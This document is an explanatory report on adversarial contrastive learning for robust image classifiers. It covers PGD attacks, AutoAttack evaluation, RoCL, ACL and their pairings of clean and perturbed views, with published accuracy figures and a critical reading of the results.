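# Adversarial contrastive learning: training robust neural networks on pairs of clean and perturbed inputs

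## What are contrastive learning and adversarial training, and why combine them?

Adversarial contrastive learning is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. The network learns to represent an image and a deliberately altered copy of it in nearly the same way, and in most versions to keep the representations of other images at a distance. The approach dates from 2020. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) presented one of the first methods, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), which was designed to make networks robust using unlabelled images. Later work extended the idea to labelled images and to models that match images with text.

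Adversarial contrastive learning combines two older techniques. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise when two altered views come from the same image. The two techniques developed separately and are easiest to understand one at a time.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed with a small perturbation chosen to make a model err. To a person, the changed image usually looks the same as the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small, undefended network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. A simple one-step attack cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

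The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. It usually applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker may change every pixel at once by up to that amount. Experiments on small colour images mostly use ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

Finding a damaging perturbation within the budget is an optimisation problem. Let L(θ, x, y) be the classifier's loss, where θ stands for the network's weights, x for the image and y for its correct label; the loss is high when the network gives the correct label little probability. Ordinary training computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights and adjusts them to bring the loss down. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient with respect to the image instead, and adjust the pixels to push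 the loss up. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this in repeated small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

In the formula, the gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves by the same step size α. S is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget. In their experiments on colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a total budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

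### Training on the attacks

If PGD produces the inputs on which a classifier fails, an obvious remedy is to train the classifier on them. Mądry and colleagues gave this remedy its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For a training set of n labelled images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

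The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation δ_i that maximises the loss for each image x_i with label y_i. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that minimise the average of these worst-case losses over the images. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two. For each batch, it runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with their perturbed versions, and takes an ordinary training step on those. Each new batch needs fresh attacks because the weights have changed. This procedure is supervised adversarial training, and both the attack and the weight update need the labels y_i.

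PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss, because the loss surface has many peaks. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone.

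On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their widened ResNet (a common type of image network) reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unperturbed images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. Both kinds of figure recur throughout this literature. Standard accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. The same network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, about ten points more than against PGD.

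So making a network more robust lowers its standard accuracy. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a method that makes this trade-off adjustable. It adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image. The penalty is based on the largest gap an attacker can create between the network's outputs for the clean image and for a perturbed copy. Only the ordinary loss needs the image's label. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered standard accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

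Adversarial training has other drawbacks. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class, so the method needs large networks. It is also slow, typically taking more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### Why a PGD figure can flatter

A model's accuracy under any single attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because an image it classifies correctly under PGD may be misclassified under another attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that this bound was loose for many published defences.

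They traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck on a poor plateau, and to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this unintentionally by scaling up the network's output scores, which changes none of its decisions. The network then looks robust because the attack has stalled. On one defence in their sample, accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on cross-entropy and 40.22% under a more varied set of attacks.

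That set is AutoAttack. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for a particular defence:

- a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, run on cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm, run on a loss that rescaling the outputs cannot blunt;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

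A test image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points. Well-regarded defences lost less. The model of Mądry and colleagues fell from the 47.04% reported by then to 44.04%, and TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. AutoAttack soon became the common test of robustness, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, ranked more than 120 models with it by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

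The main white-box results in the RoCL paper were measured with PGD. A sound PGD result can reasonably be expected to drop by about three points under AutoAttack, and a much larger drop is possible.

Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but has 100 classes. STL-10 has ten classes and larger images of 96 by 96 pixels. It suits methods that learn without labels because it has 100,000 unlabelled images and 5,000 labelled training images.

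### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning instead addresses the problem of learning useful representations of images without labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which RoCL and several of its successors build on.

SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two views of each, 2N in total, by applying random augmentations (cropping and resizing, colour distortion, and blurring). An encoder f, typically a ResNet, turns each view into a vector h, its representation. A projection head g, a small network with one hidden layer, turns h into another vector z, and the training loss applies to z. After training, the experimenter discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

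The loss sets the network a matching exercise. Take one view, the anchor, with vector z_i. The other view of the same image is its positive, z_j. The remaining 2(N − 1) views in the batch, which come from other images, are its negatives. SimCLR measures the resemblance of two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

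It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones and ignores the vectors' lengths. The loss for the pair is then

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where k runs over all views in the batch except the anchor itself. The positive therefore appears in the denominator as well as in the numerator, which makes the fraction a probability: the probability of picking the right partner out of 2N − 1 candidates. The loss is low when the anchor resembles its positive much more than it resembles the negatives. Averaging over every view as anchor gives the loss for the batch. Chen and colleagues called it NT-Xent, but the more common name is InfoNCE, and *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) writes SimCLR's loss that way.

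The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between near and far candidates. If the positive has similarity 0.9 to the anchor and a negative has similarity 0.5, the positive counts about 2.2 times as much as the negative at τ = 0.5 and about 55 times as much at τ = 0.1. A low temperature also concentrates the training signal on the negatives that most resemble the anchor. Chen and colleagues found that a middle setting worked best. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a linear classifier on the learned representation scored 64.4% at τ = 0.1, against 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

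Contrastive learning needs no human labels, because the program records which views came from which image. What the encoder learns depends on the augmentations, because it is trained to ignore the differences they create between views. With crops alone, the encoder can match two views by colour, since crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and it need not learn much about the objects. Adding colour distortion removes that shortcut.

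The encoder learns to ignore the random changes only partly. When Chen and colleagues included rotation among them, a classifier could still recover an image's rotation from h with 67.6% accuracy, but from the projected vector z it managed only 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The projection head had removed most of the rotation information that remained in h. This was good for SimCLR, because h makes a better representation for later tasks. It is less helpful for robustness, because a contrastive loss enforces stability at z, while the eventual classifier uses h.

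A linear classifier on SimCLR's representation reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 four times the usual width. This matched the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 trained entirely with labels.

### Turning an encoder into a classifier

An encoder outputs a vector, not a class, so measuring its standard or robust accuracy requires adding a classifier. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, group the options by whether the encoder is frozen or retrained and whether the inputs are clean or adversarial. Three of these four combinations matter here.

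| Protocol | What changes | Labelled training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear fine-tuning | A new linear layer; the encoder stays frozen | Clean |
| Adversarial linear fine-tuning | A new linear layer; the encoder stays frozen | Adversarial |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | The new layer and the whole encoder | Adversarial |

All three use labels, so "label-free" describes only the pretraining. They also measure different things. In standard linear fine-tuning, the classifier is trained without adversarial examples, so any robustness must come from the encoder. Adversarial full fine-tuning is supervised adversarial training from a better starting point. Pretraining may contribute little to a high score there, so the score is informative only when compared with that of the same training from random weights.

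### Why contrastive training alone is not enough

An encoder that tolerates heavy cropping and recolouring still fails under adversarial changes of 3% in pixel brightness. Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version with PGD at ε = 8/255. SimCLR with a standard linear classifier had 91.25% standard accuracy and 0.63% robust accuracy. Supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to treat images of the same class as positives for each other, did better on clean images, at 94.05%, but worse under attack, at 0.08%. An ordinary classifier trained without a contrastive loss had 92.82% standard accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

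Under attack, these networks did far worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten classes. Using the larger ResNet-50 did not help SimCLR, whose robust accuracy dropped to 0.07%. PGD's tendency to overestimate robustness does not matter here, because a stronger attack could only have lowered these figures.

This is probably because augmentations are random and attacks are not. The crops in Kim and colleagues' training could discard up to 92% of a picture, a far larger change than any the attacker makes. But a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and a random draw will almost never change all of them in the particular combination that misleads the network. PGD searches for that combination. Even within the attack budget, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was considerably higher at the peaks PGD found than at a random point. Training on random views teaches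 the encoder to ignore typical changes, but not the worst ones.

### The case for combining them

Both techniques specify a set of input changes that should not affect the network's output, and penalise the network when they do. Contrastive learning samples these changes at random, while adversarial training searches for the worst one. The penalty in TRADES already comes close to combining the two, since it trains the network to give a clean image and its perturbed copy the same output, much as SimCLR does with two views of an image, but without negatives.

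Combining the two methods mainly means replacing the classification loss in adversarial training's min-max problem with the contrastive loss, as Qi and Shah (2022) show in their survey, *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*. The attacker then perturbs a view to raise the contrastive loss. This is called an instance-wise attack, and it requires no label. The survey also warns that "adversarial" can mean something else in contrastive learning. Some methods with that name perturb internal features instead of the image, usually to provide harder negatives. They aim to improve accuracy on clean data, whereas the methods in this report aim for robustness to attacks.

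The practical reason to combine the two methods is to reduce the need for labelled data. Chen, Liu and colleagues point to earlier findings that learning a robust classifier takes significantly more examples than learning an ordinary one, and labels are expensive. Researchers had already used unlabelled images in adversarial training, but Kim and colleagues observe that those methods still needed some labelled data because they generated their attacks against classes. With a contrastive attack, the pretraining stage needs no labels.

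The immediate forerunner was work by Chen, Liu and colleagues, who applied adversarial training to self-supervised pretraining a few months before RoCL, using other tasks in place of the contrastive one. Their networks learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, to put shuffled patches back in order (Jigsaw), or to pick the right patch for a gap (Selfie). Each task is a classification problem whose answers come from the image itself, so PGD applies with little change. After adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the best single task, Selfie, beat adversarial training from scratch by 3.83 percentage points in robust accuracy and 1.3 in standard accuracy. It also reached its best robust accuracy after 50 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 99 for training from scratch.

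When they compared the grid's combinations, however, they found that most of the gain in robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning with labels, while robust pretraining mainly made that stage faster. No one had yet built an encoder that was robust before any training on labels, and Kim and colleagues aimed to do so with RoCL.

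## How can a network be attacked and trained without labels?

RoCL runs PGD on SimCLR's contrastive loss, which needs no labels, and trains the encoder on the resulting perturbed views. Kim and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2020. Two related papers appeared at the same conference, *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, which introduced ACL, and *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, which introduced CLAE.

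For each batch of images, RoCL works as follows:

1. Make two views of every image with random augmentations.
2. Run PGD on one of the two views to raise its contrastive loss.
3. Add the perturbed view to the image's positives.
4. Update the encoder and the projection head to lower the loss.

### The instance-wise attack

Let t(x) and t′(x) be the two views of an image x. The attack starts from t(x) and repeats this step:

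$$t(x)^{i+1} = \Pi_{B(t(x),\epsilon)}\left(t(x)^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{t(x)^{i}}\, L_{\mathrm{con}}\left(t(x)^{i}, \{t'(x)\}, \{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\}\right)\right)\right)$$

This is ordinary PGD with InfoNCE, written L_con, in place of the classification loss. The three arguments of L_con are the anchor, its positives and its negatives. B is the set of images within the budget ε of t(x), and Π is again the projection. The loss rises if the anchor becomes less similar to t′(x) or more similar to a view of another image. A step along the gradient usually causes both changes.

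Kim and colleagues used seven steps of size 0.007 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with a budget of 0.0314 (8/255). Five steps in one direction can move a pixel value from its starting point to the edge of the budget. Because the attack perturbs an augmented view, the same photograph yields a different adversarial example each time it is used in training.

One NeurIPS reviewer objected to the name "instance-wise" because ordinary adversarial perturbations are also specific to one image. In their published reply, the researchers offered to call it an "instance-identity attack" instead. That name describes it better, since the attack makes the network mistake one image for another, but the final paper kept the original.

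An instance-wise attack can raise the contrastive loss without changing any classification, for example by making one frog look like a different frog. But Kim and colleagues' transfer experiment suggests that the attack also causes class errors, and in this test it caused more of them than an attack that used labels. They made two sets of adversarial examples against a RoCL encoder and tested both on a ResNet-18 trained with supervised adversarial training. The ResNet-18 was 69.83% accurate on examples from ordinary PGD, made with labels and a linear classifier, and 47.25% accurate on examples from the instance-wise attack, made through the projection head. A network trained with TRADES showed the same pattern, at 64.81% and 46.22%.

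### One attack in numbers

A small example shows what the attack does to the loss. Suppose that an anchor has one positive and three negatives, and that the temperature is 0.5, as in RoCL. InfoNCE divides each similarity by the temperature and takes the exponential:

| Compared with the anchor | Similarity before | Exponential before | Similarity after | Exponential after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.2 | 1.49 |
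| First negative | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.7 | 4.06 |
| Second negative | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Third negative | −0.1 | 0.82 | −0.1 | 0.82 |
| Sum | | 9.09 | | 7.37 |

Before the attack, the positive's share of the sum is 6.05/9.09, or 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67, about 0.41. After the attack, its share falls to 1.49/7.37, or 0.20, and the loss rises to about 1.60. Read as probabilities, these shares mean that the probability the network assigns to the right partner drops from 67% to 20%. It now assigns 55% to the first negative, a view of a different image.

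The training step then counteracts both changes. The derivative of the loss with respect to each similarity determines how strongly the step pushes or pulls on it. For a negative, the derivative is the negative's probability divided by the temperature. For the positive, it is one minus the positive's probability, divided by the temperature, with the opposite sign. After the attack, the pull on the positive is 1.59, compared with 0.67 before. The push on the first negative is 1.10, and the pushes on the other two are 0.27 and 0.22. Most of the push falls on the first negative because the attack has made it the most likely wrong answer. The weight update moves the perturbed view back towards its true partner and away from the image that the network confused it with.

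### The two terms of the training loss

The example used the perturbed view as the anchor. RoCL's full loss does this in its second term, but gives that term little weight:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{con}}\left(t(x), \{t'(x), t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}\}, \{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\}\right) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{con}}\left(t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}, \{t'(x)\}, \{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\}\right)$$

Here t(x)^adv is the perturbed view. The first term takes the clean view t(x) as its anchor and uses both the other clean view, t′(x), and the perturbed view as positives. It draws all three together and pushes the anchor away from other images. The second term is the loss that the attack raised. It draws the perturbed view towards t′(x) and pushes it away from other images directly. Kim and colleagues set the second term's weight, λ, to 1/256.

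One reviewer asked why the perturbed view could not be the only positive. The researchers answered that they needed both positives because they wanted both standard and robust accuracy. However, the RoCL paper's version of InfoNCE with several positives adds up their exponentials before taking the logarithm, so a good match with one positive can make up for a bad match with another.

Suppose the clean anchor in the example has similarity 0.9 to t′(x) but only 0.2 to its perturbed copy. The first term is then −log(7.54/10.58), or 0.34, which is lower than the 0.41 for the clean pair alone, even though the network matches the perturbed copy poorly. The first term's pull on the perturbed copy is about 0.11. This is a quarter of its pull on the clean positive, but much stronger than the second term's pull on the perturbed view, which is 1.59/256, or about 0.006.

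This seems to imply that the second term hardly matters, though the evidence is mixed. The submitted paper left the term out of the main text, and a reviewer who found it in the supplement thought it was important and that the method was rather sensitive to its weight. The researchers replied that it added only 1.07 percentage points of robust accuracy, and put it in the main text of the final version.

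Their own tests on CIFAR-10, with a shorter training run of 500 epochs, partly support the reviewer. Across weights from 1/16 to 1/512, robust accuracy ranged from 35.12% to 38.05%. Replacing t′(x) with t(x) as the positive in the second term had a larger effect, lowering robust accuracy from 36.71% to 29.97%. This may be because t(x) has the same crop and colours as the perturbed view, so matching them is too easy for the network to learn much.

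### Where labels come back in

A reviewer who favoured acceptance thought it an overstatement to say that RoCL trains robust networks without labels, because the classifier on top of the encoder still needs them. Kim and colleagues agreed to claim only that RoCL learns robust *representations* without labels.

Another reviewer questioned measuring robustness with standard linear fine-tuning. The reviewer argued that robustness is about how well a network performs a particular task, so fine-tuning the whole network would be a more sensible test. The researchers replied that this would obscure what the pretraining had contributed. Still, someone who wants the most robust classifier possible has little reason to keep the encoder frozen. Two reviewers raised their scores after the reply, and the meta-review rated the paper "a solid poster".

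### Which loss should the attack raise?

RoCL's attack raises the same loss that the training lowers, but it does not have to. Kim and colleagues also tried three simpler attacks, which only move the perturbed view away from its positive and ignore the negatives. The attacks differ in how they measure the distance: by mean squared error, by Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences) or by cosine similarity. All the results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a standard linear classifier, under PGD at ε = 8/255:

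| Loss used in the training attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.71% | 40.27% |
| Mean squared error | 88.35% | 40.12% |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40% | 21.05% |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49% | 9.30% |

The researchers concluded that the contrastive loss was the most effective of the four. But its robust accuracy is only 0.15 percentage points higher than that of mean squared error, a difference of 15 of the 10,000 test images, and they report no repeated runs to show whether the gap is more than chance. Mean squared error is 4.64 points better on standard accuracy. The contrastive attack leads more clearly only at twice the budget (16/255), with 9.55% against 7.88%. The encoder trained with the squared-error attack seems better for most purposes.

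The attack does not seem to need negatives, at least when the training loss still has them. But the choice of distance matters a great deal. Cosine similarity failed where mean squared error succeeded, and Kim and colleagues do not explain why.

When the attack moved the view away from the original, unaugmented image instead of t′(x), standard accuracy rose by about four points, to 87.96%, and robust accuracy fell by about four points, to 36.6%. The paper nonetheless describes performance as consistent across the two targets.

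*Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with RoCL, reports that simply raising the training loss, as this kind of attack does, often produces ineffective adversarial examples. An attack that only moves a view away from its positive can move it in any direction, and many directions do not bring it close to another class. The problem is worst in methods that train without negatives, such as SimSiam, which pulls two views of an image together without pushing different images apart. Trained with a simple attack on its own loss, SimSiam reached 32.28% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.89% for RoCL in the same experiments.

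Their remedy, TARO, picks a target for each image from the same batch and perturbs the image to resemble that target. It chooses the target using a score that combines how similar the two images' representations are and how uncertain the network's output is for the candidate. The score uses no labels, but the choices still follow the classes to some extent. For aeroplane images, about a third of the chosen targets were ships or birds, the two classes that a supervised robust network most readily confused with aeroplanes. Random choice among ten equally common classes would give a fifth.

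TARO raised SimSiam's robust accuracy from 32.28% to 44.71%. Randomly chosen targets already gave 42.85%, so most of the gain came from simply having a target. RoCL gained much less, rising from 42.89% to 45.37% with TARO and to 43.45% with random targets. This is probably because RoCL's contrastive attack already moves the view towards other images, so a chosen target can only improve the direction.

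### Why more attack steps do not prove robustness

The RoCL ablations measure robust accuracy against PGD with 20 steps. To check that 20 steps were enough, Kim and colleagues ran the attack for longer. RoCL's robust accuracy fell from 40.27% after 20 steps to 39.80% after 40 and 39.74% after 100, and they concluded that RoCL stays robust however many steps the attacker takes.

The check is sound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does not, the attack has probably run for long enough. By this standard 40 steps were enough for RoCL, since another 60 fooled the network on only about six more images. But the check does not rule out adversarial examples that this attack would miss however long it ran.

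Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD often gets stuck in a loop. When the gradient points out of the permitted region, PGD takes a step and the projection puts the image back on the boundary. The next step may lead to a second boundary point, and the one after that back to the first. Because the step size is fixed and each step depends only on the current image, PGD repeats the same sequence forever once it returns to an earlier image. If no image in the loop fools the network, the test image will count as robust however many more steps PGD takes, even though an attack with another starting point, loss or step size might succeed. Because of such plateaus, Croce and Hein called it misleading to judge an attack's strength by its number of steps.

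*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives an example of accuracy levelling off above its true worst-case value. The defence, an ensemble of small networks, had an accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 under the initial attack. A larger step size reduced this to 26%, 50 steps to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which further steps made no difference. Repeating the attack three times for each image lowered accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers, reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repetitions.

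The robust accuracy measured with PGD can also be nearly right once it levels off. On ImageNet, according to Doldo and colleagues, PGD usually comes within one percentage point of the robust accuracy measured with a full set of attacks. Trying other attacks is the only way to check. The gap was much larger for RoCL when Kim, Ha and colleagues retested it, with 42.89% robust accuracy under PGD and 27.19% under AutoAttack.

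A reviewer had raised a similar concern about an optional step in RoCL that averages the encoder's output over 30 random augmentations of a test image before classifying it. Such randomness can make a network look robust, because an attack based on the gradient for one random draw may fail on the next. The reviewer asked for a test with Expectation over Transformation, an attack that averages gradients over many draws. The optional step improved standard accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered robust accuracy under this attack from 37.28% to 33.24%.

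### What the attack costs

Each PGD step requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The steps cannot run in parallel, because each gradient is computed at the point where the previous step ended.

In each update, SimCLR runs a forward and a backward pass on two views of each image. RoCL first runs seven such passes on one view for the attack, then updates on three views, so it takes ten passes per image instead of two, or about five times the computation. This count assumes that the program computes the vectors of the unperturbed views once and reuses them during the attack. Supervised adversarial training with seven steps takes a similar amount of computation, with eight passes per image compared with one in ordinary training.

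Contrastive training also tends to take a long time. Kim and colleagues trained RoCL for 1,000 epochs, which took 41.7 hours on two consumer graphics cards, though they reported that accuracy was sufficiently high after 500. Kim, Ha and colleagues reported that TARO's search for targets adds less than 5% to the training time.

It is less clear how much the batch size adds to the computation. Kim, Ha and colleagues list the large batches that contrastive learning needs as a drawback of RoCL and ACL. But when a reviewer of the RoCL paper doubted that a batch of 256 images could be enough, the RoCL researchers replied that it was enough on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In their shorter training runs, robust accuracy was about 37% with 256 images, 38.05% with 512 and 34.98% with 1,024.

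## Which clean and perturbed versions should be drawn together?

RoCL draws together two clean views of an image and a perturbed copy of one of them. The trainer could instead perturb both views, or match clean views only with clean ones and perturbed views only with perturbed ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared such pairings in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. They called their method Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL), a name that later writers also use for the whole family of methods.

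### Three pairings

All three versions of ACL start from SimCLR's two augmented views of an image and use InfoNCE for both the attack and the training.

- Two perturbed views: PGD perturbs both views at once to make them as dissimilar as possible, and the training step pulls them back together. The encoder never sees a clean image during pretraining.
- A mixed pair: PGD perturbs one view, and the training step matches it with the other view, which stays clean. RoCL's second term does the same.
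- The dual stream: the trainer keeps both clean views and also makes a perturbed copy of each. One loss matches the clean views with each other, and another matches the perturbed copies with each other.

The dual stream worked best, and "ACL" without qualification usually means this version. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Make two views of every image, x̃_i and x̃_j, with random augmentations.
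2. Run five steps of PGD on both views together to find perturbations δ_i and δ_j that raise the contrastive loss between them.
3. Compute the contrastive loss for the clean pair and for the perturbed pair, and add the two.
4. Update the network to lower the sum.

The sum is

$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{con}}\left(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j;\, \theta, \theta_{bn}\right) + \alpha\, \ell_{\mathrm{con}}\left(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i, \tilde{x}_j+\delta_j;\, \theta, \theta_{bn}^{adv}\right)$$

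Here θ stands for the weights that clean and perturbed inputs share. The normalisation layers have separate parameters, θ_bn for clean inputs and θ_bn^adv for perturbed ones. Jiang and colleagues set α to 1, so both losses count equally. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards Robust Foundation Models* generalises this by multiplying the perturbed loss by 1 + ω and the clean loss by 1 − ω. Setting ω to 0 gives the dual stream, and setting it to 1 leaves only the two perturbed views.

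Neither term compares a clean view with a perturbed one, so the dual stream links the two kinds of input only through the shared weights. Yet the usual argument for adversarial contrastive learning is that an image and its perturbed copy should have similar representations. A later method, Adversarial Invariant Regularization (AIR), adds a term that measures how closely each perturbed view matches the original image and its own clean view, and penalises differences in this match between one augmentation and another. The ICLR Blogposts article describes the aim as maximising agreement among all the versions, but the term is smallest when agreement is equal under both augmentations, even if that agreement is low.

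### What the comparison found

Jiang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each pairing and then applied adversarial full fine-tuning with the TRADES loss. Robust accuracy is under PGD:

| Pretraining | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR (two clean views) | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Two perturbed views | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| Mixed pair | 80.82% | 52.11% |
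| Dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Perturbing both views raised robust accuracy only 0.15 percentage points above SimCLR's and lowered standard accuracy below that of a network with no pretraining. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the severity of the task, which rewards only worst-case agreement and so degrades the features. An encoder can lower this loss by ignoring details that a small perturbation can alter, even those that would help classify clean images. The attacker can also use a full perturbation budget on each view to separate the pair, with no clean image to offset the effect.

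The other results fit this explanation. Leaving one view clean raised standard accuracy by 2.14 points, and the dual stream, which has a separate loss for clean views, raised it by another 1.37. But the experiment did not measure which details the encoders kept. Every weight also changed during fine-tuning, before the test, so the table shows only the differences that remained after fine-tuning.

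The dual stream also requires the most computation. Counted as for RoCL, it takes 14 passes per image, 10 for five attack steps on two views and 4 for an update on four views. SimCLR takes two. The mixed pair takes about seven, half as many as the dual stream, and gets most of the gain in robustness.

Pretraining matters more for speed than for final accuracy. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the dual-stream network reached 47.38% robust accuracy on held-out images, which took a randomly initialised network 74 more epochs. Its final gain was 3.46 points, compared with 0.47 for Selfie, the patch-filling task. Selfie gained far more in its original tests, so the benefit of pretraining seems to depend heavily on how the comparison network is trained.

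*Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (Xu and Yang, 2020) introduced AMOC, which combines a clean-pair loss with a mixed-pair loss and stores negatives from earlier batches in two memory banks, one clean and one adversarial. AMOC keeps the clean loss that helped the dual stream, but matches each perturbed view with a clean one.

### Dual batch normalisation

A network that trains on clean and perturbed images together has a problem with batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel of the network's intermediate output:

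$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. At test time, the layer uses running averages of these statistics. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights.

Xie and Yuille argued in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) that clean and adversarial images behave like samples from two different domains. If so, statistics computed over a mixture of the two fit neither. They proposed dual batch normalisation, which uses separate statistics, scales and shifts for clean and adversarial inputs in each layer but shares the rest of the network. ACL uses it for the mixed pair and the dual stream.

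The effect was large. These are the results after adversarial full fine-tuning, with standard accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

| Pairing | One shared set | Two sets, clean one used | Two sets, adversarial one used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pair | 75.15% / 35.60% | 81.54% / 51.59% | 80.82% / 52.11% |
| Dual stream | 73.15% / 40.10% | 82.46% / 52.36% | 82.19% / 52.82% |

Both pairings did worse than no pretraining with a shared set. With two sets, it hardly mattered which one the network used, because the whole network went through adversarial fine-tuning afterwards.

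With a frozen encoder, the choice of set determined whether the classifier was robust. A standard linear classifier on the dual-stream encoder had 91.02% standard and 0.20% robust accuracy with the clean set, and 79.76% and 30.31% with the adversarial set. Adversarial training of the linear layer raised robust accuracy to 44.22% with the adversarial set but lowered standard accuracy to 74.22%. With the clean set, robust accuracy was still only 0.28% after adversarial training.

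The encoder behaves like two networks that share most of their weights. One resembles SimCLR, with high standard accuracy and almost no robustness, and the other is robust but has lower standard accuracy. A user who does not know whether an image has been attacked must choose one of the two in advance, and so cannot get both 91.02% standard accuracy and 30.31% robust accuracy.

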